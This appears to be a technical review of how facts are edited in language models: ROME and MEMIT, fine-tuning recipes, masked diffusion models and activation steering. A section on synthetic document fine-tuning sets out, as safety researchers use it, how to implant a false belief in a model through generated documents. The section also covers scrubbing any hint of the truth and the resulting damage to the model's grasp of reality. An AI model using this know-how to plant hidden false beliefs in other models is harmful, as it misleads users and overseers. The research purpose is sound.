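The edit should make the key $k_* = (1, 1)$ return $v_* = (1, 3)$. At present it returns $(1, 1)$, so the gap is $(0, 2)$. Next, $C^{-1}k_* = (0.25, 1)$, and its product with $k_*$ is $0.25 + 1 = 1.25$. Dividing the gap by 1.25 gives $\Lambda = (0, 1.6)$, so

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0\\1.6\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.25&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.4&2.6\end{pmatrix}$$

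The new matrix sends $(1, 1)$ to $(1, 3)$, as required. The output for the key $(4, -1)$ is unchanged, because $0.25 \times 4 - 1 \times 1 = 0$, so the multiple for that key is zero.

The edit does change the outputs for the two stored keys. $(2, 0)$ now returns $(2, 0.8)$ and $(0, 1)$ returns $(0, 2.6)$, for a total squared error of $0.8^2 + 1.6^2 = 3.2$. An edit that ignored $C$ would add the row $(1, 1)$ instead of $(0.4, 1.6)$. It would also map $k_*$ to the right value, but the stored keys would return $(2, 2)$ and $(0, 2)$, for a total squared error of 5. Using $C$ moves the change away from directions in which the stored keys are large. Some damage is unavoidable with only two dimensions, but a real layer has thousands, so a new key can overlap much less with most of the others.

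### What the original tests found

Meng and colleagues applied ROME to layer 18 of GPT-2 XL, near the centre of the MLP effect in their traces. They tested 7,500 CounterFact edits on GPT-2 XL and 2,000 on GPT-J, one at a time, and used the probability comparison for all three scores.

| Model | Efficacy | Paraphrases | Specificity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
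| GPT-2 XL, after ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 | 23.6 |
| GPT-J, after ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 | 91.5 |

Specificity fell by 2.7 points on GPT-2 XL and 4.1 on GPT-J. Constrained fine-tuning, the next-best method on GPT-J, scored only 68.7 overall, mainly because fewer than half of its edits carried over to paraphrases.

Text generated by the edited models shows more clearly what ROME does. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he often worked with "a fellow physician", Joseph Lister. It still wrongly described the physicist Robert Millikan as an astronomer, as it had before the edit. After an edit moved Liberty Island to Scotland, the model placed Loch Lomond nearby. But when an edit made Microsoft the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, the model wrote that Microsoft had used the game for years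 as a standard for Microsoft Office. Meng and colleagues call this essence drift. The divergence term in the search for $v_*$ is meant to prevent it, but evidently doesn't always succeed.

They also asked 15 volunteers to compare texts written after 50 different edits. The volunteers were 1.8 times more likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact than text from constrained fine-tuning, but 1.3 times less likely to rate it as more fluent. One edit made Shanghai the twin city of Tirana, and the model had to continue a sentence about the language people speak there. ROME's version mentioned the Chinese, then moved on to China's economy and the fall of the yuan. All three raters found it the most consistent with the edit but found the fine-tuned model's text more fluent. The automatic fluency score had missed this loss because it mostly detects repetition.

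Changing a fact in both directions takes two edits because ROME stores the new value under a key that the model computes at the end of "Eiffel Tower". Given "The Eiffel Tower is in", the model computes that key and retrieves the new value before it has to answer. It doesn't compute the key when given "The most famous tower in Rome is the", because that prompt doesn't contain the name.

### Does locating a fact tell you where to edit it?

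To support their theory, Meng and colleagues tried ROME at every combination of layer and token position in GPT-2 XL. It worked best at the last subject token, and paraphrase scores peaked at layer 18, close to where the MLP traces peak. They also fine-tuned the attention weights of layer 33, the centre of the attention effect. The model then placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome when given the edit prompt, but still described it as a symbol of France when asked what the Eiffel Tower is. After a ROME edit, it described the tower as the symbol of Rome. This comparison changes both the algorithm and the location, so it is weaker evidence than the sweep over layers.

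The sweep compares averages across facts. But if tracing finds where a model stores a fact, an individual fact whose trace peaks at layer 17 should be easier to edit there than one whose trace peaks at layer 3. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on GPT-J. ROME normally edits layer 6 of this model, and both ROME and MEMIT can edit it successfully at layers 4 to 9. However, many facts have their strongest traces elsewhere, for instance at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

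They chose 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly and edited each one separately at nine layers, from the first to the last. They scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the new object's probability it achieved:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{P_{\text{after}}[o^*] - P_{\text{before}}[o^*]}{1 - P_{\text{before}}[o^*]}$$

For each fact and layer, they also measured the tracing effect, which is the share of the lost probability that restoring the MLP outputs recovered. They restored outputs in windows of five layers and used the token with the largest effect.

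At layer 6, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13, so facts with stronger traces there were slightly harder to edit. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. In a linear regression by Hase and colleagues, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%, so the tracing effect added only 0.1 percentage points to what the layer explained.

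These numbers are limited because ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer except the last, which leaves little variation among facts for a trace to predict. The high figure for layer choice may largely reflect the failures at the last layer. But Hase and colleagues got similar results when they scored paraphrases and specificity, used zsRE or GPT-2 XL, and located facts by setting activations to zero.

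They also tested whether tracing was more useful for other editing tasks. Knowing where a fact is might help more with erasing it than with overwriting it, so they tried erasing the old fact, strengthening it, and making the model give the answer it gives when the subject is noisy. In a fourth task, which they call fact forcing, the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite noise in the subject's vectors, which closely matches what the restored run does. They tried all of these with ROME, MEMIT and two versions of constrained fine-tuning. Averaged over all tasks and methods, layer choice explained 58.5% of the variation. This left much more for tracing to explain, yet tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. The clearest link was in fact forcing with fine-tuning, where tracing added about 3 points.

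Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can work at a layer where the trace is weak because a strong enough addition to the residual stream from one layer can outweigh what five or ten others contribute. They write that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

This is close to the conjecture that any middle layer could store any fact, so the result contradicts the original theory less than it may seem to. But the two papers cite conflicting evidence. Meng and colleagues cite a study in which reordering a transformer's layers made little difference to its behaviour. Hase and colleagues cite work in which swapping layers did great damage, and they find it puzzling that edits succeed at so many layers.

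Causal tracing pointed to the MLPs at the last subject token. That token is also the best position for a ROME edit on average, and editing experiments supported the choice of MLPs. Hase and colleagues accept both points and think tracing does show where a model carries information about a fact. But their results undermine the use of a trace to choose the layer, and the argument that a successful edit proves the fact was stored there. An edit that succeeds at layer 6 doesn't show that the old fact was in layer 6, because it would probably have succeeded at layer 17 as well.

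Hase and colleagues used short English prompts and two models, the larger of which has 6 billion parameters, which limits how far their findings generalise. They also didn't test fact by fact whether traces predict the best token to edit, so the best-supported part of the theory still relies on averages across facts.

### The same claim in models that read in both directions

The importance of the last subject token could be a side effect of the way GPT models process text. They process it only from left to right, so the end of "Eiffel Tower" is the first position at which the whole name is available. Masked diffusion models don't have this restriction, because every position can draw on every other one. They start with a row of blanks (masks) after the prompt and fill them in over several steps.

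Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared two masked diffusion models with ordinary ones of about the same size. They paired LLaDA-8B with Llama 3 8B, and Dream 7B with Qwen2.5 7B, from which Dream was adapted. In all four models, causal tracing identified the early-to-middle MLP layers at the last subject token. This counts against the idea that the site is a side effect of reading left to right.

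The effect was weaker in the diffusion models, even for facts to which both models in a pair gave similar probabilities. LLaDA's peak effect was 18% to 57% of Llama's, depending on the probability, and Dream's was 41% to 72% of Qwen's. Park and Jo conclude that diffusion models spread recall over more layers and positions.

They then used MEMIT to insert 500 facts at once at different positions and layers. The last subject token was again the best position, but the traces did not reliably show which layer to edit. In LLaDA, trace strength and editing success had a rank correlation of 0.98 across layers. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits still worked well in later layers where the trace had faded. Two other ways of locating facts agreed almost perfectly with the tracing results in Dream, so tracing errors can't easily explain the mismatch.

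A smaller diffusion model, DiffuGPT-m, departs from the pattern in another way, with a trace that peaks at the first token of the subject. Editing there succeeded for 62% of facts, compared with 91% at the last token. Park and Jo chose the layers for their main experiments by trying each range of four layers on 500 facts and keeping the best. Testing layers this way is probably the safest approach for anyone using a locate-and-edit method on a new model.

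Finding the right place did not guarantee a successful edit. The next results are the percentages of edits after which the model wrote the full new object. The facts came from another dataset, KAMEL, with 200 edits for each length of the new object.

| Tokens in the new object | Llama 3 | LLaDA | Qwen2.5 | Dream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 92 | 100 | 97 |
| 2 | 95 | 60 | 99 | 88 |
| 3 | 92 | 33 | 97 | 47 |
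| 4 | 89 | 27 | 95 | 34 |

The problem is in the search for $v_*$. Park and Jo's first version searched for a value that made the model predict all the new tokens while they were all still blank. When a diffusion model writes an answer of more than one token, it fills in some blanks before others, so it soon reaches half-finished states that the search never covered. With "trance" as the new object, split into "tr" and "ance", LLaDA sometimes wrote "dance" or "trit".

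Including half-finished answers in the search raised the success rate for four-token objects from 27% to 73% in LLaDA and from 34% to 80% in Dream. The edit's location and the weight-update formula stayed the same. The problem would have been hard to detect with CounterFact, because about 98% of its new objects are a single token for these models.

### What a successful edit changes inside the model

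Causal tracing examines the model before an edit and poorly predicts the best layer, so Cao and colleagues looked at what had changed after the edit. For each method, they compared about 50 successful and 50 failed edits on GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B. The methods were ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning and in-context editing, which puts the new fact and some worked examples into the prompt.

Their analysis gives each attention and MLP layer a score for each possible answer. If $h$ is the residual stream just before a component adds its output $c$, the score for a token $y$ is

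$$\log p(y \mid h + c) - \log p(y \mid h)$$

where the probabilities come from the logit lens. A positive score means that the component makes $y$ more likely. Cao and colleagues calculated the scores for the old and new objects before and after each edit, then took the difference.

All four methods produced a similar pattern. Attention in the middle and later layers did most to promote the new object, while attention and MLP layers together suppressed the old one. The MLP layers did very little to promote the new object in GPT-2 XL, but they helped a little in Llama 2.

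This finding is compatible with ROME, even though ROME changes an MLP and leaves attention alone. Cao and colleagues took their scores at the last position of the prompt, whereas ROME relies on what its MLP layer writes at the end of the subject. Only attention can carry that information from one position to the other. Most of the effect measured at the end of the prompt would therefore be attributed to attention, even if the edited MLP supplied all the new information. The finding fits both the original account of ROME and that of Geva and colleagues, in which attention extracts the answer from the subject's vector.

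In-context editing supports the same conclusion. It changes no weights but still produces a similar pattern, so the pattern can't show where a model stores an edited fact. The pattern is better evidence about how the new answer reaches the output, and Cao and colleagues used it for that purpose, to choose the layers for their own steering method, MEGA. Even then it is only suggestive, because the scores come from observing the edited models without switching any component off, and they may be too low for early layers whose contribution the model's final step can't yet decode.

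## How fine-tuning changes a fact

Fine-tuning did badly in the ROME paper, and most later research on editing treated it as a weak baseline. Much of the weakness came from how fine-tuning was set up. When researchers changed the training texts or their order, fine-tuning matched or beat specialised editing methods on several benchmarks.

### One sentence, one layer

Meng and colleagues' baseline, FT, fine-tunes only $W_{proj}$ in one MLP layer, and its only training text is the edit prompt with the new answer. For example, gradient descent adjusts this matrix to raise the probability of "Rome" after "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". Training stops when the loss, $-\log P[o^* \mid p]$, falls to 0.03, a probability of about 97%.

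On GPT-J, FT reached 100% efficacy and 96.6% on paraphrases, but specificity fell from 83.0% to 10.3%. An edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome would usually have made the model place the Louvre there too. Before the edits, the right answer to a nearby prompt was on average 7.3 percentage points more probable than the false one. Afterwards, the false answer was more probable by 50.7 points.

Nothing in the loss mentions the Louvre, so training has no reason to leave it in Paris. The gradient also ties the change to more than the subject. Let $k_i$ be the vector that enters $W$ (short for $W_{proj}$) at position $i$ of the edit prompt, and $g_i$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the output of $W$ at that position. One step of ordinary gradient descent with step size $\eta$ then changes the output for any other key $k$ by

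$$W'k - Wk = -\eta \sum_i (k_i^T k)\, g_i$$

The sum covers the whole prompt, including "is located in the city of". A question about the Louvre's location can contain the same words, so many of its keys overlap with those of the edit prompt and pick up part of the same change. ROME uses only the key at the end of the subject's name, and $C^{-1}$ reduces that key's overlap with others. (The formula is only approximate for FT, because Meng and colleagues used Adam, a version of gradient descent that rescales each entry of the update.)

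The choice of layer may matter too. Meng and colleagues trained only layer 21 of GPT-J's 28 layers because specificity had a local peak there in a trial on 50 facts. By that layer, the vector at the end of the prompt may already point towards "Paris", whether the prompt is about the Louvre or the Eiffel Tower. A change that turns "Paris" into "Rome" there would affect both prompts.

The second baseline, constrained fine-tuning (FT+L), clamps each weight to within $\epsilon$ of its original value. With an $\epsilon$ of 0.00005 on GPT-J, it scored 78.6% on specificity but only 47.9% on paraphrases.

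Capping how much each weight can change also limits how much the output of $W$ can change for any single key. Training therefore probably has to combine small changes at many positions of the edit prompt to make "Rome" likely, and a differently worded question reproduces only some of those changes.

Text generated by GPT-2 XL shows both problems. After plain fine-tuning had changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model also wrote that the physicist Robert Millikan's field was the study of the human mind. After FT+L, the model wrote that Curie developed vaccines with other scientists, but when it continued the sentence "My favorite scientist is Pierre Curie", it again described his discovery of radium.

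The cap may not fully explain the higher specificity on GPT-J, because FT+L trained layer 0 there and FT trained layer 21. The comparison is cleaner on GPT-2 XL, where FT trained layer 1 and FT+L trained layer 0. FT+L again did far better than FT on specificity and far worse on paraphrases. So the trade-off is real, but both baselines are weak forms of fine-tuning, because neither trains on a second wording of the new fact or on any fact that should stay the same.

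### Better training texts

Gangadhar and Stratos (2024), in *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning*, kept the algorithm standard and changed what the model trains on. First, they masked the prompt so that only the words after it count towards the loss. Given "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of Rome", the model learns to predict only "Rome", whereas ordinary fine-tuning trains it to predict every word of the sentence. The FT baseline in the ROME paper already masked the prompt, so masking cannot explain any advantage over that baseline.

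Their second change was to add training examples. The full loss is

$$-\sum_{(p,\,o)\,\in\,E\,\cup\,P\,\cup\,R} \log P(o \mid p)$$

where $E$ contains the edits, $P$ contains the same edits in other contexts, and $R$ contains facts that should stay as they are. Although Gangadhar and Stratos call the examples in $P$ paraphrases, the wording of the fact doesn't change. The unedited model writes a few random words, such as "The present invention relates", and these go in front of the edit prompt. ROME uses similar beginnings when it calculates its key. The facts in $R$ come from the part of the benchmark that researchers set aside for training, with any fact used in the evaluation removed.

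Each of the 10,000 edits was supplemented with 15 generated paraphrases and 20 random unedited facts, which makes 360,000 training examples. GPT-J was trained on all of them with LoRA, adding one component of the method at a time. The CounterFact results use the probability comparison, and the last column is the harmonic mean.

| Method (10,000 edits, GPT-J) | Efficacy | Paraphrases | Specificity | Overall |
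|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 50.3 |
| MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 85.8 |
| Fine-tuning on whole sentences | 79.6 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 52.8 |
| Fine-tuning on answers only | 97.1 | 62.1 | 34.7 | 54.3 |
| Answers only, with paraphrases | 100.0 | 92.5 | 38.0 | 63.7 |
| Answers only, with paraphrases and unedited facts | 98.8 | 93.6 | 72.0 | 86.5 |

Masking the prompt mainly improves efficacy. Adding paraphrases to the training data improves generalisation, and adding unedited facts nearly doubles specificity. With all three changes, fine-tuning matches MEMIT. ROME does badly because it was designed to insert one fact at a time.

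The improvement did not come from LoRA. On GPT-2 XL, the same recipe scored 85.4 overall with LoRA and 86.9 when Gangadhar and Stratos trained all the weights. Training only layers 3 to 5 of GPT-J, without LoRA, raised the overall score to 91.1. These layers are among those MEMIT edits, so advice about where to edit can also help fine-tuning.

The single-edit experiments used GPT-2 XL and replaced the random unedited facts with the 15 most similar ones found. Each edit took about 1.4 seconds. This fine-tuning method scored 83.1 overall on CounterFact, compared with 65.1 for the original FT baseline and 89.2 for ROME. On zsRE, it scored 51.4 and ROME scored 47.9, though zsRE hardly tests specificity.

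These scores probably overstate fine-tuning's performance somewhat. Its training data includes unedited facts from the same benchmark, in the same form as the test questions, so the model is trained on the kind of question used to measure specificity. ROME and MEMIT don't have this advantage because they protect other facts using statistics from Wikipedia.

The recipe also made the model's writing much less fluent. After 10,000 edits, GPT-J's fluency score was 352, compared with 622 before the edits and 620 after MEMIT. Training only on short answers gives the model no examples of longer text. Gangadhar and Stratos restored most of the fluency by adding a second loss on ordinary Wikipedia text, with a weight of 10%. The fluency score rose to 609, and the overall edit score fell only from 86.5 to 84.8.

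Fine-tuning changed the repaired model's answers, but the model still rarely used its new facts in free text about the same subjects. Its consistency score was 29.2, compared with 29.4 for the unedited model and 40.1 for MEMIT.

### The order in which the model sees the edits

Many researchers who compared editors on long series of edits put fine-tuning at another disadvantage. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) examined existing code and found that it usually trained on one edit until the model had memorised it, then moved on to the next and never returned, which they call depth-first training. Standard fine-tuning is breadth-first. It goes through the whole set of edits several times and makes a small adjustment for each batch.

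Suppose a fact about the Eiffel Tower is the first of 1,000 edits. In depth-first training, the model trains on it for a few steps, then on the 999 other edits, which all change the same weights. In breadth-first training, the model returns to the Eiffel Tower edit in every pass, so training can correct any damage from the other edits.

Yang and colleagues tested this with FT-M, a fine-tuning method that masks the prompt and trains weights at a location taken from locate-and-edit research. They made 1,000 zsRE edits to Llama 3 8B and updated the weights after every example in both conditions, so only the order of the updates differed. Efficacy was 75.3% with depth-first training and 99.7% with breadth-first training. The score on paraphrases was also higher with breadth-first training, at 91.8% compared with 67.2%.

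They also divided the edits into five groups of 200. By the end of depth-first training, the model retained 96% of the edits in the last group but only 51% of those in the first. After five breadth-first passes, it retained 97% to 99% of the edits in each group.

The effect was even larger for AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA that gives more capacity to the most important matrices. Its efficacy rose from 3.8% to 90.5%. Two other fine-tuning methods had near-zero efficacy in either order. One trains on only the last token of the answer, and the other trains too few weights.

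Switching from depth-first to breadth-first training did not reliably protect the model's other abilities. Yang and colleagues measured these by average accuracy on five benchmarks covering general knowledge, factual questions, sentiment, translation and school mathematics. Unedited Llama 3 8B scored 57.3. After FT-M, it scored 28.3 with depth-first training and 39.3 with breadth-first training. On Mistral 7B, the switch lowered FT-M's score from 18.1 to 15.6. Larger batches helped FT-M considerably, because averaging over many edits gives a steadier gradient than a single edit, but they slightly lowered its score on paraphrases.

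Yang and colleagues then looked for the best place to train. They tried 160 places in Llama 3 8B, five in each of its 32 layers. Efficacy was close to perfect almost everywhere, which fits the finding by Hase and colleagues that ROME edits succeed at nearly every layer. Early layers gave the best results on paraphrases, and later layers did less damage to general abilities. Yang and colleagues prioritised general abilities and trained $W_{proj}$ in layer 22. They call the complete method LocFT-BF, for localised fine-tuning with a breadth-first pipeline.

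Yang and colleagues then made 3,000 edits with LocFT-BF and six specialised editors, including RLEdit, which trains a second network to predict weight changes. The models wrote their own answers, which is a stricter test than the probability comparison. For every method, they added an end-of-text marker to the target answers so that the models would learn to stop after answering. The table gives some of the results for Llama 3 8B.

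| Method | zsRE efficacy | zsRE paraphrases | General ability | CounterFact efficacy | CounterFact paraphrases | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 26.2 | 23.3 | 25.7 | 71.9 | 48.5 | 19.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5 | 40.6 | 54.7 | 94.3 | 39.9 | 54.1 |
| RLEdit | 66.7 | 59.4 | 57.4 | 65.3 | 33.2 | 55.5 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.0 | 75.8 | 57.0 | 99.7 | 33.2 | 57.1 |

Yang and colleagues tested LocFT-BF on three models and three datasets. It had the highest efficacy on all of them, by an average of 33.7 points over the next-best method. It did worst on CounterFact's paraphrases, where it got 11.8% right on Qwen2.5 7B, compared with 40.9% for MEMIT. They attribute this to the irrelevant text that comes before these prompts. MEMIT and AlphaEdit already use examples with random text at the beginning. When Yang and colleagues trained LocFT-BF on similar examples, it overtook both.

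Their largest test inserted 100,000 zsRE facts into Qwen2.5 72B. Efficacy was 99.8% and the score on paraphrases was 57.6%, while the general ability score fell from 64.8 to 62.5. Few other editing experiments have made so many edits to such a large model.

The main limitation of these results is that Yang and colleagues measured general ability instead of specificity. Their benchmarks can detect whether a model has forgotten how to translate, but not whether an edit to another fact has made it place the Louvre in Rome. Poor specificity was the original reason fine-tuning looked bad as an editing method. LocFT-BF may well have poor specificity too, because it doesn't train on unedited facts. When Gangadhar and Stratos left those facts out while training layers 3 to 5 of GPT-J, specificity was 54.2%, compared with 80.2% when they included them.

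The other concerns the comparison with locate-and-edit methods, which also do better when they can process all the edits together. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used MEMIT and AlphaEdit to make CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B in sequence, and both methods failed after about 2,000 edits. Batch editing, which calculates a single weight change for all the edits, still worked with 10,000. Liu and colleagues also derived a sequential update that gives the same weights as batch editing, apart from rounding errors. Part of LocFT-BF's lead may therefore come from training on every edit again in each pass, an advantage that the methods it was compared with didn't have.

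Whether this advantage is fair depends on the task. Depth-first training simulates corrections that arrive one at a time and must each take effect immediately. Yang and colleagues reply that real corrections rarely arrive under such strict conditions, and that a developer can collect them into small batches or retrain on the accumulated set whenever a new one comes in. This takes little time for a few thousand short facts, since their method needs less than a second per edit, but it requires the developer to keep every past edit.

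### Synthetic documents

All the methods so far train on short statements. Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) is much closer to how a model first learns facts, from many texts that mention a fact for different reasons. Slocum and colleagues use SDF to implant one false claim at a time, for example that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F.

Researchers first describe a world in which the claim is true, so that the later documents don't contradict each other. Without this description, if the claim were that gravity follows an inverse cube law, one document might say that the year has a different length and another that it doesn't.

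**Document types and ideas.** A language model then proposes types of document, followed by specific ideas for each. This variety makes it harder for the fine-tuned model to learn a particular sentence instead of the claim. Slocum and colleagues compared SDF with fine-tuning on paraphrases of the description and found that document diversity was a key reason SDF generalised well.

Sutradhar and Roger, who use a similar pipeline, plan this variety by combining eighteen document types with six styles, three lengths and four ways of treating the fact. A document may state the fact, elaborate on it, mention it in passing or assume it. Documents of the last two kinds resemble ordinary writing, in which people seldom state familiar facts outright.

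**Drafting and revision.** The language model writes the documents, then criticises and revises them. In Sutradhar and Roger's version, the final revision removes placeholders, hedging and any hint of the true fact. Without it, some documents would teach the model being trained that the claim is doubtful or that the text is artificial.

Revision misses some faults because they are visible only across the whole collection. In *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, Højmark and Scheurer (2026) of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, report once finding 439,000 occurrences of the name "Sarah Chen" in their SDF documents. They solved this by listing names and phrases to avoid and putting randomly generated names into the prompts. They also recommend reading a first batch of about five documents and correcting the description before generating the rest.

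Slocum and colleagues put the same short tag at the start of every synthetic document and leave it out of the loss. The model therefore doesn't learn to write the tag, but learns that text after it tends to be about baking cakes at 450 °F. Ordinary conversations don't contain the tag, so the model should be less likely to bring up the claim when nobody has asked about baking.

**Ordinary web pages.** Slocum and colleagues also mix in an equal number of pages from C4, a large public collection of web text. Much like the unedited facts in Gangadhar and Stratos's recipe, these pages train the model to keep predicting other text as before. Slocum and colleagues found that without the tag and the web pages, the model too often mentioned the implanted claim when answering unrelated questions.

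Finally, they train a chat model with LoRA on the whole mixture, using the same loss as in its original training. The model learns to predict every token except the tag, whereas Gangadhar and Stratos masked everything but the answer. Their prompts carried no new information, but a synthetic document has reasons, examples and consequences throughout the text. LoRA makes it practical to train a model as large as Llama 3.3 70B.

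SDF needs far more text than the other methods. Forty thousand documents of about 500 tokens each come to roughly 20 million tokens for a single claim. Højmark and Scheurer used about the same number of tokens in 9,600 longer documents. They also tried repeating fewer documents while keeping the total number of tokens fixed. In several experiments, three passes over the documents produced the best recall and the largest change in behaviour, even though the model saw less variety.

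They also tried to save training time by exaggerating the effect of a short SDF run. If $z_{SDF}$ and $z_{base}$ are the scores that the trained and original models give to each possible next token, the combined score is

$$z = z_{SDF} + \alpha\,(z_{SDF} - z_{base})$$

A positive $\alpha$ moves the output further in the direction training had already moved it. This had an effect, but the gain over slightly longer training was too small to justify running two models at once.

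Slocum and colleagues found that SDF implanted claims more deeply than AlphaEdit or prompting did, but claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as the one about gravity, remained fragile.

### Side effects of synthetic documents

The tag and the web pages keep the model from mentioning the implanted claim where it is irrelevant, but they can also keep the model from using it when it matters. Højmark and Scheurer's models often answered direct questions about a claim correctly, then ignored it during a relevant task. For this reason they dropped the tag, and in some experiments the web pages too. However, they also report Slocum and colleagues' finding that an implanted claim can be easier to recognise as false without the web pages.

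Another way to make a model use a claim is to write documents that resemble the intended task. A general document about European regulators preferring defensive programming might not affect how a model rewrites code in the programming language TypeScript. A document about what those regulators require when someone rewrites a TypeScript service is more likely to. Højmark and Scheurer improved recall most by putting the actual test prompts in front of the training documents. However, some models then started writing like web pages and became much worse as chat assistants, so the researchers largely gave up the technique. Training on the test prompts also makes a successful test less informative, because the model has learned to connect the claim with those particular prompts.

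Even the usual recipe can damage a chat model, because the training documents are not conversations. Højmark and Scheurer found that models sometimes gave a normal answer, then kept going with random tokens or text that looked like a web document. This happened in 2% to 10% of responses in some runs with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but almost never with Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. Adding stop tokens to the documents did not solve the problem.

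They hadn't been tracking general abilities, but when a reader asked, they tested some of their models on IFEval, which measures how well a model follows instructions, and MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and found that performance had dropped. Another commenter said that applying SDF before the training that turns a model into a chat assistant might prevent this. The commenter's team had done this with Nvidia's Nemotron 3 120B and reported that the model used the implanted knowledge and was as capable as a version without it. The team had not yet published these results.

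SDF can also weaken a model's sense of what is real. Sutradhar and Roger used a test devised by Nutter and colleagues (2026), which gives the model the text "Is Hogwarts real or fictional? It is" and measures how likely it is to continue with "real" rather than "fictional". They did this for 24 real things and 24 fictional ones. If $p(e)$ is the probability of "real" for the thing $e$, the score is

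$$\text{reality separation} = \text{mean of } p(e) \text{ over real things} - \text{mean of } p(e) \text{ over fictional things}$$

A model that always tells the two apart scores 1, and one that can't tell them apart scores 0. The fictional things included famous ones, such as Hogwarts, and others that Sutradhar and Roger made up, such as the Ondari River.

Sutradhar and Roger applied the test to versions of Qwen3-8B that they had trained by SDF, each on a single false fact. These models lost much of the original model's ability to tell real things from invented ones, probably because training on thousands of confident documents about something untrue teaches a general lesson as well as the particular claim. Their runs used 10,000 documents and a fairly small model, so the loss might be smaller with Slocum and colleagues' recipe.

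Safety researchers usually want SDF to produce the original model with one changed belief, and a model with this kind of damage is a poor substitute. Standard benchmarks may not reveal the damage. Sutradhar and Roger found no difference beyond noise between the fine-tuned and original models on MMLU (general knowledge), GPQA (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school mathematics).

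## How a steering vector is found and applied

How well activation steering works, and how much damage it does, depends on how researchers extract the steering vector, where they add it and how strongly.

### From contrasting texts to a vector

Researchers start with two sets of texts, one that shows the target concept and one that shows its opposite or has nothing to do with it. They run the model on every text and save the residual stream at one layer, either at a chosen token or averaged over all tokens. The usual steering vector is the difference between the two averages:

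$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{j \in P} h_j \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{j \in N} h_j$$

Here $P$ is the set of texts with the concept, $N$ is the set without it, and $h_j$ is the activation saved for text $j$. Whatever the two sets have in common mostly cancels out. To steer the model, researchers add a multiple of $v$ to the residual stream at the same layer while the model runs:

$$h' = h + a\,v$$

The number $a$ is the strength, and a negative $a$ pushes the model away from the concept.

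For example, suppose a model's activations consist of two numbers, which it uses as its scores for "Paris" and "Rome", in that order. Two sentences that place the Eiffel Tower in Rome have the activations $(2, 5)$ and $(3, 4)$. The same sentences with "Paris" in place of "Rome" have $(4, 3)$ and $(3, 2)$. The averages are $(2.5, 4.5)$ for Rome and $(3.5, 2.5)$ for Paris, and subtracting the second from the first gives $v = (-1, 2)$.

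For the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", the model's activation is $(4, 1)$. "Paris" leads by 3 points, which softmax turns into odds of about 20 to 1. Each unit of strength reduces this lead by 3 points. At $a = 0.5$ the activation becomes $(3.5, 2)$, and the model still outputs "Paris". At $a = 1.2$ it becomes $(2.8, 3.4)$, and the model outputs "Rome".

The same vector also affects the model's answer to a question about the Louvre. Suppose the activation there is $(5, 1)$, which favours "Paris" more strongly. At $a = 1.2$ it becomes $(3.8, 3.4)$ and the model still answers "Paris", but at $a = 1.5$ it becomes $(3.5, 4)$ and the model answers "Rome" for the Louvre too.

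### One pair or many

In 2023, Turner and colleagues introduced Activation Addition and tested it on GPT-2 XL. The method calculates the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts and adds it at the beginning of the text the model is processing. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) reports that Activation Addition did not work consistently across behaviours or prompts. A single pair of prompts differs in many ways besides the concept, and the vector includes all of those differences.

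Panickssery and colleagues' contrastive activation addition (CAA) averages over hundreds of pairs. Each pair is the same multiple-choice question answered once with "A" and once with "B", and one of the answers shows the behaviour. The two texts differ only in the answer letter, which is one token, and they save the activation at that token. To steer, they add the vector at every position after the user's prompt.

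"Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition" chose the layer by testing every layer at strengths of −1 and 1 on 50 questions not used to build the vector. The effect was largest around layer 13 in Llama 2 7B Chat and at layer 14 or 15 in the 13B version. About a third of the way through the model, the activations for answers that showed the behaviour also began to separate from those for answers that didn't.

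The number of pairs needed depends on how stable the vector must be. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) computed vectors for Llama 2 7B Chat from repeated samples of training questions. The vectors varied widely when each sample had 5 to 30 questions but were nearly identical with 200 to 500, with cosine similarities above 0.99 (cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles).

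### Reading vectors and three ways to use them

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, use principal component analysis (PCA) instead of a difference of means. PCA finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. They subtract one activation from the other in each pair and scale every difference to the same length. If the order within pairs is fixed, they also flip the sign of every other difference before applying PCA. PCA measures only variation around the average, so without the flips it would not find a direction that all the differences share.

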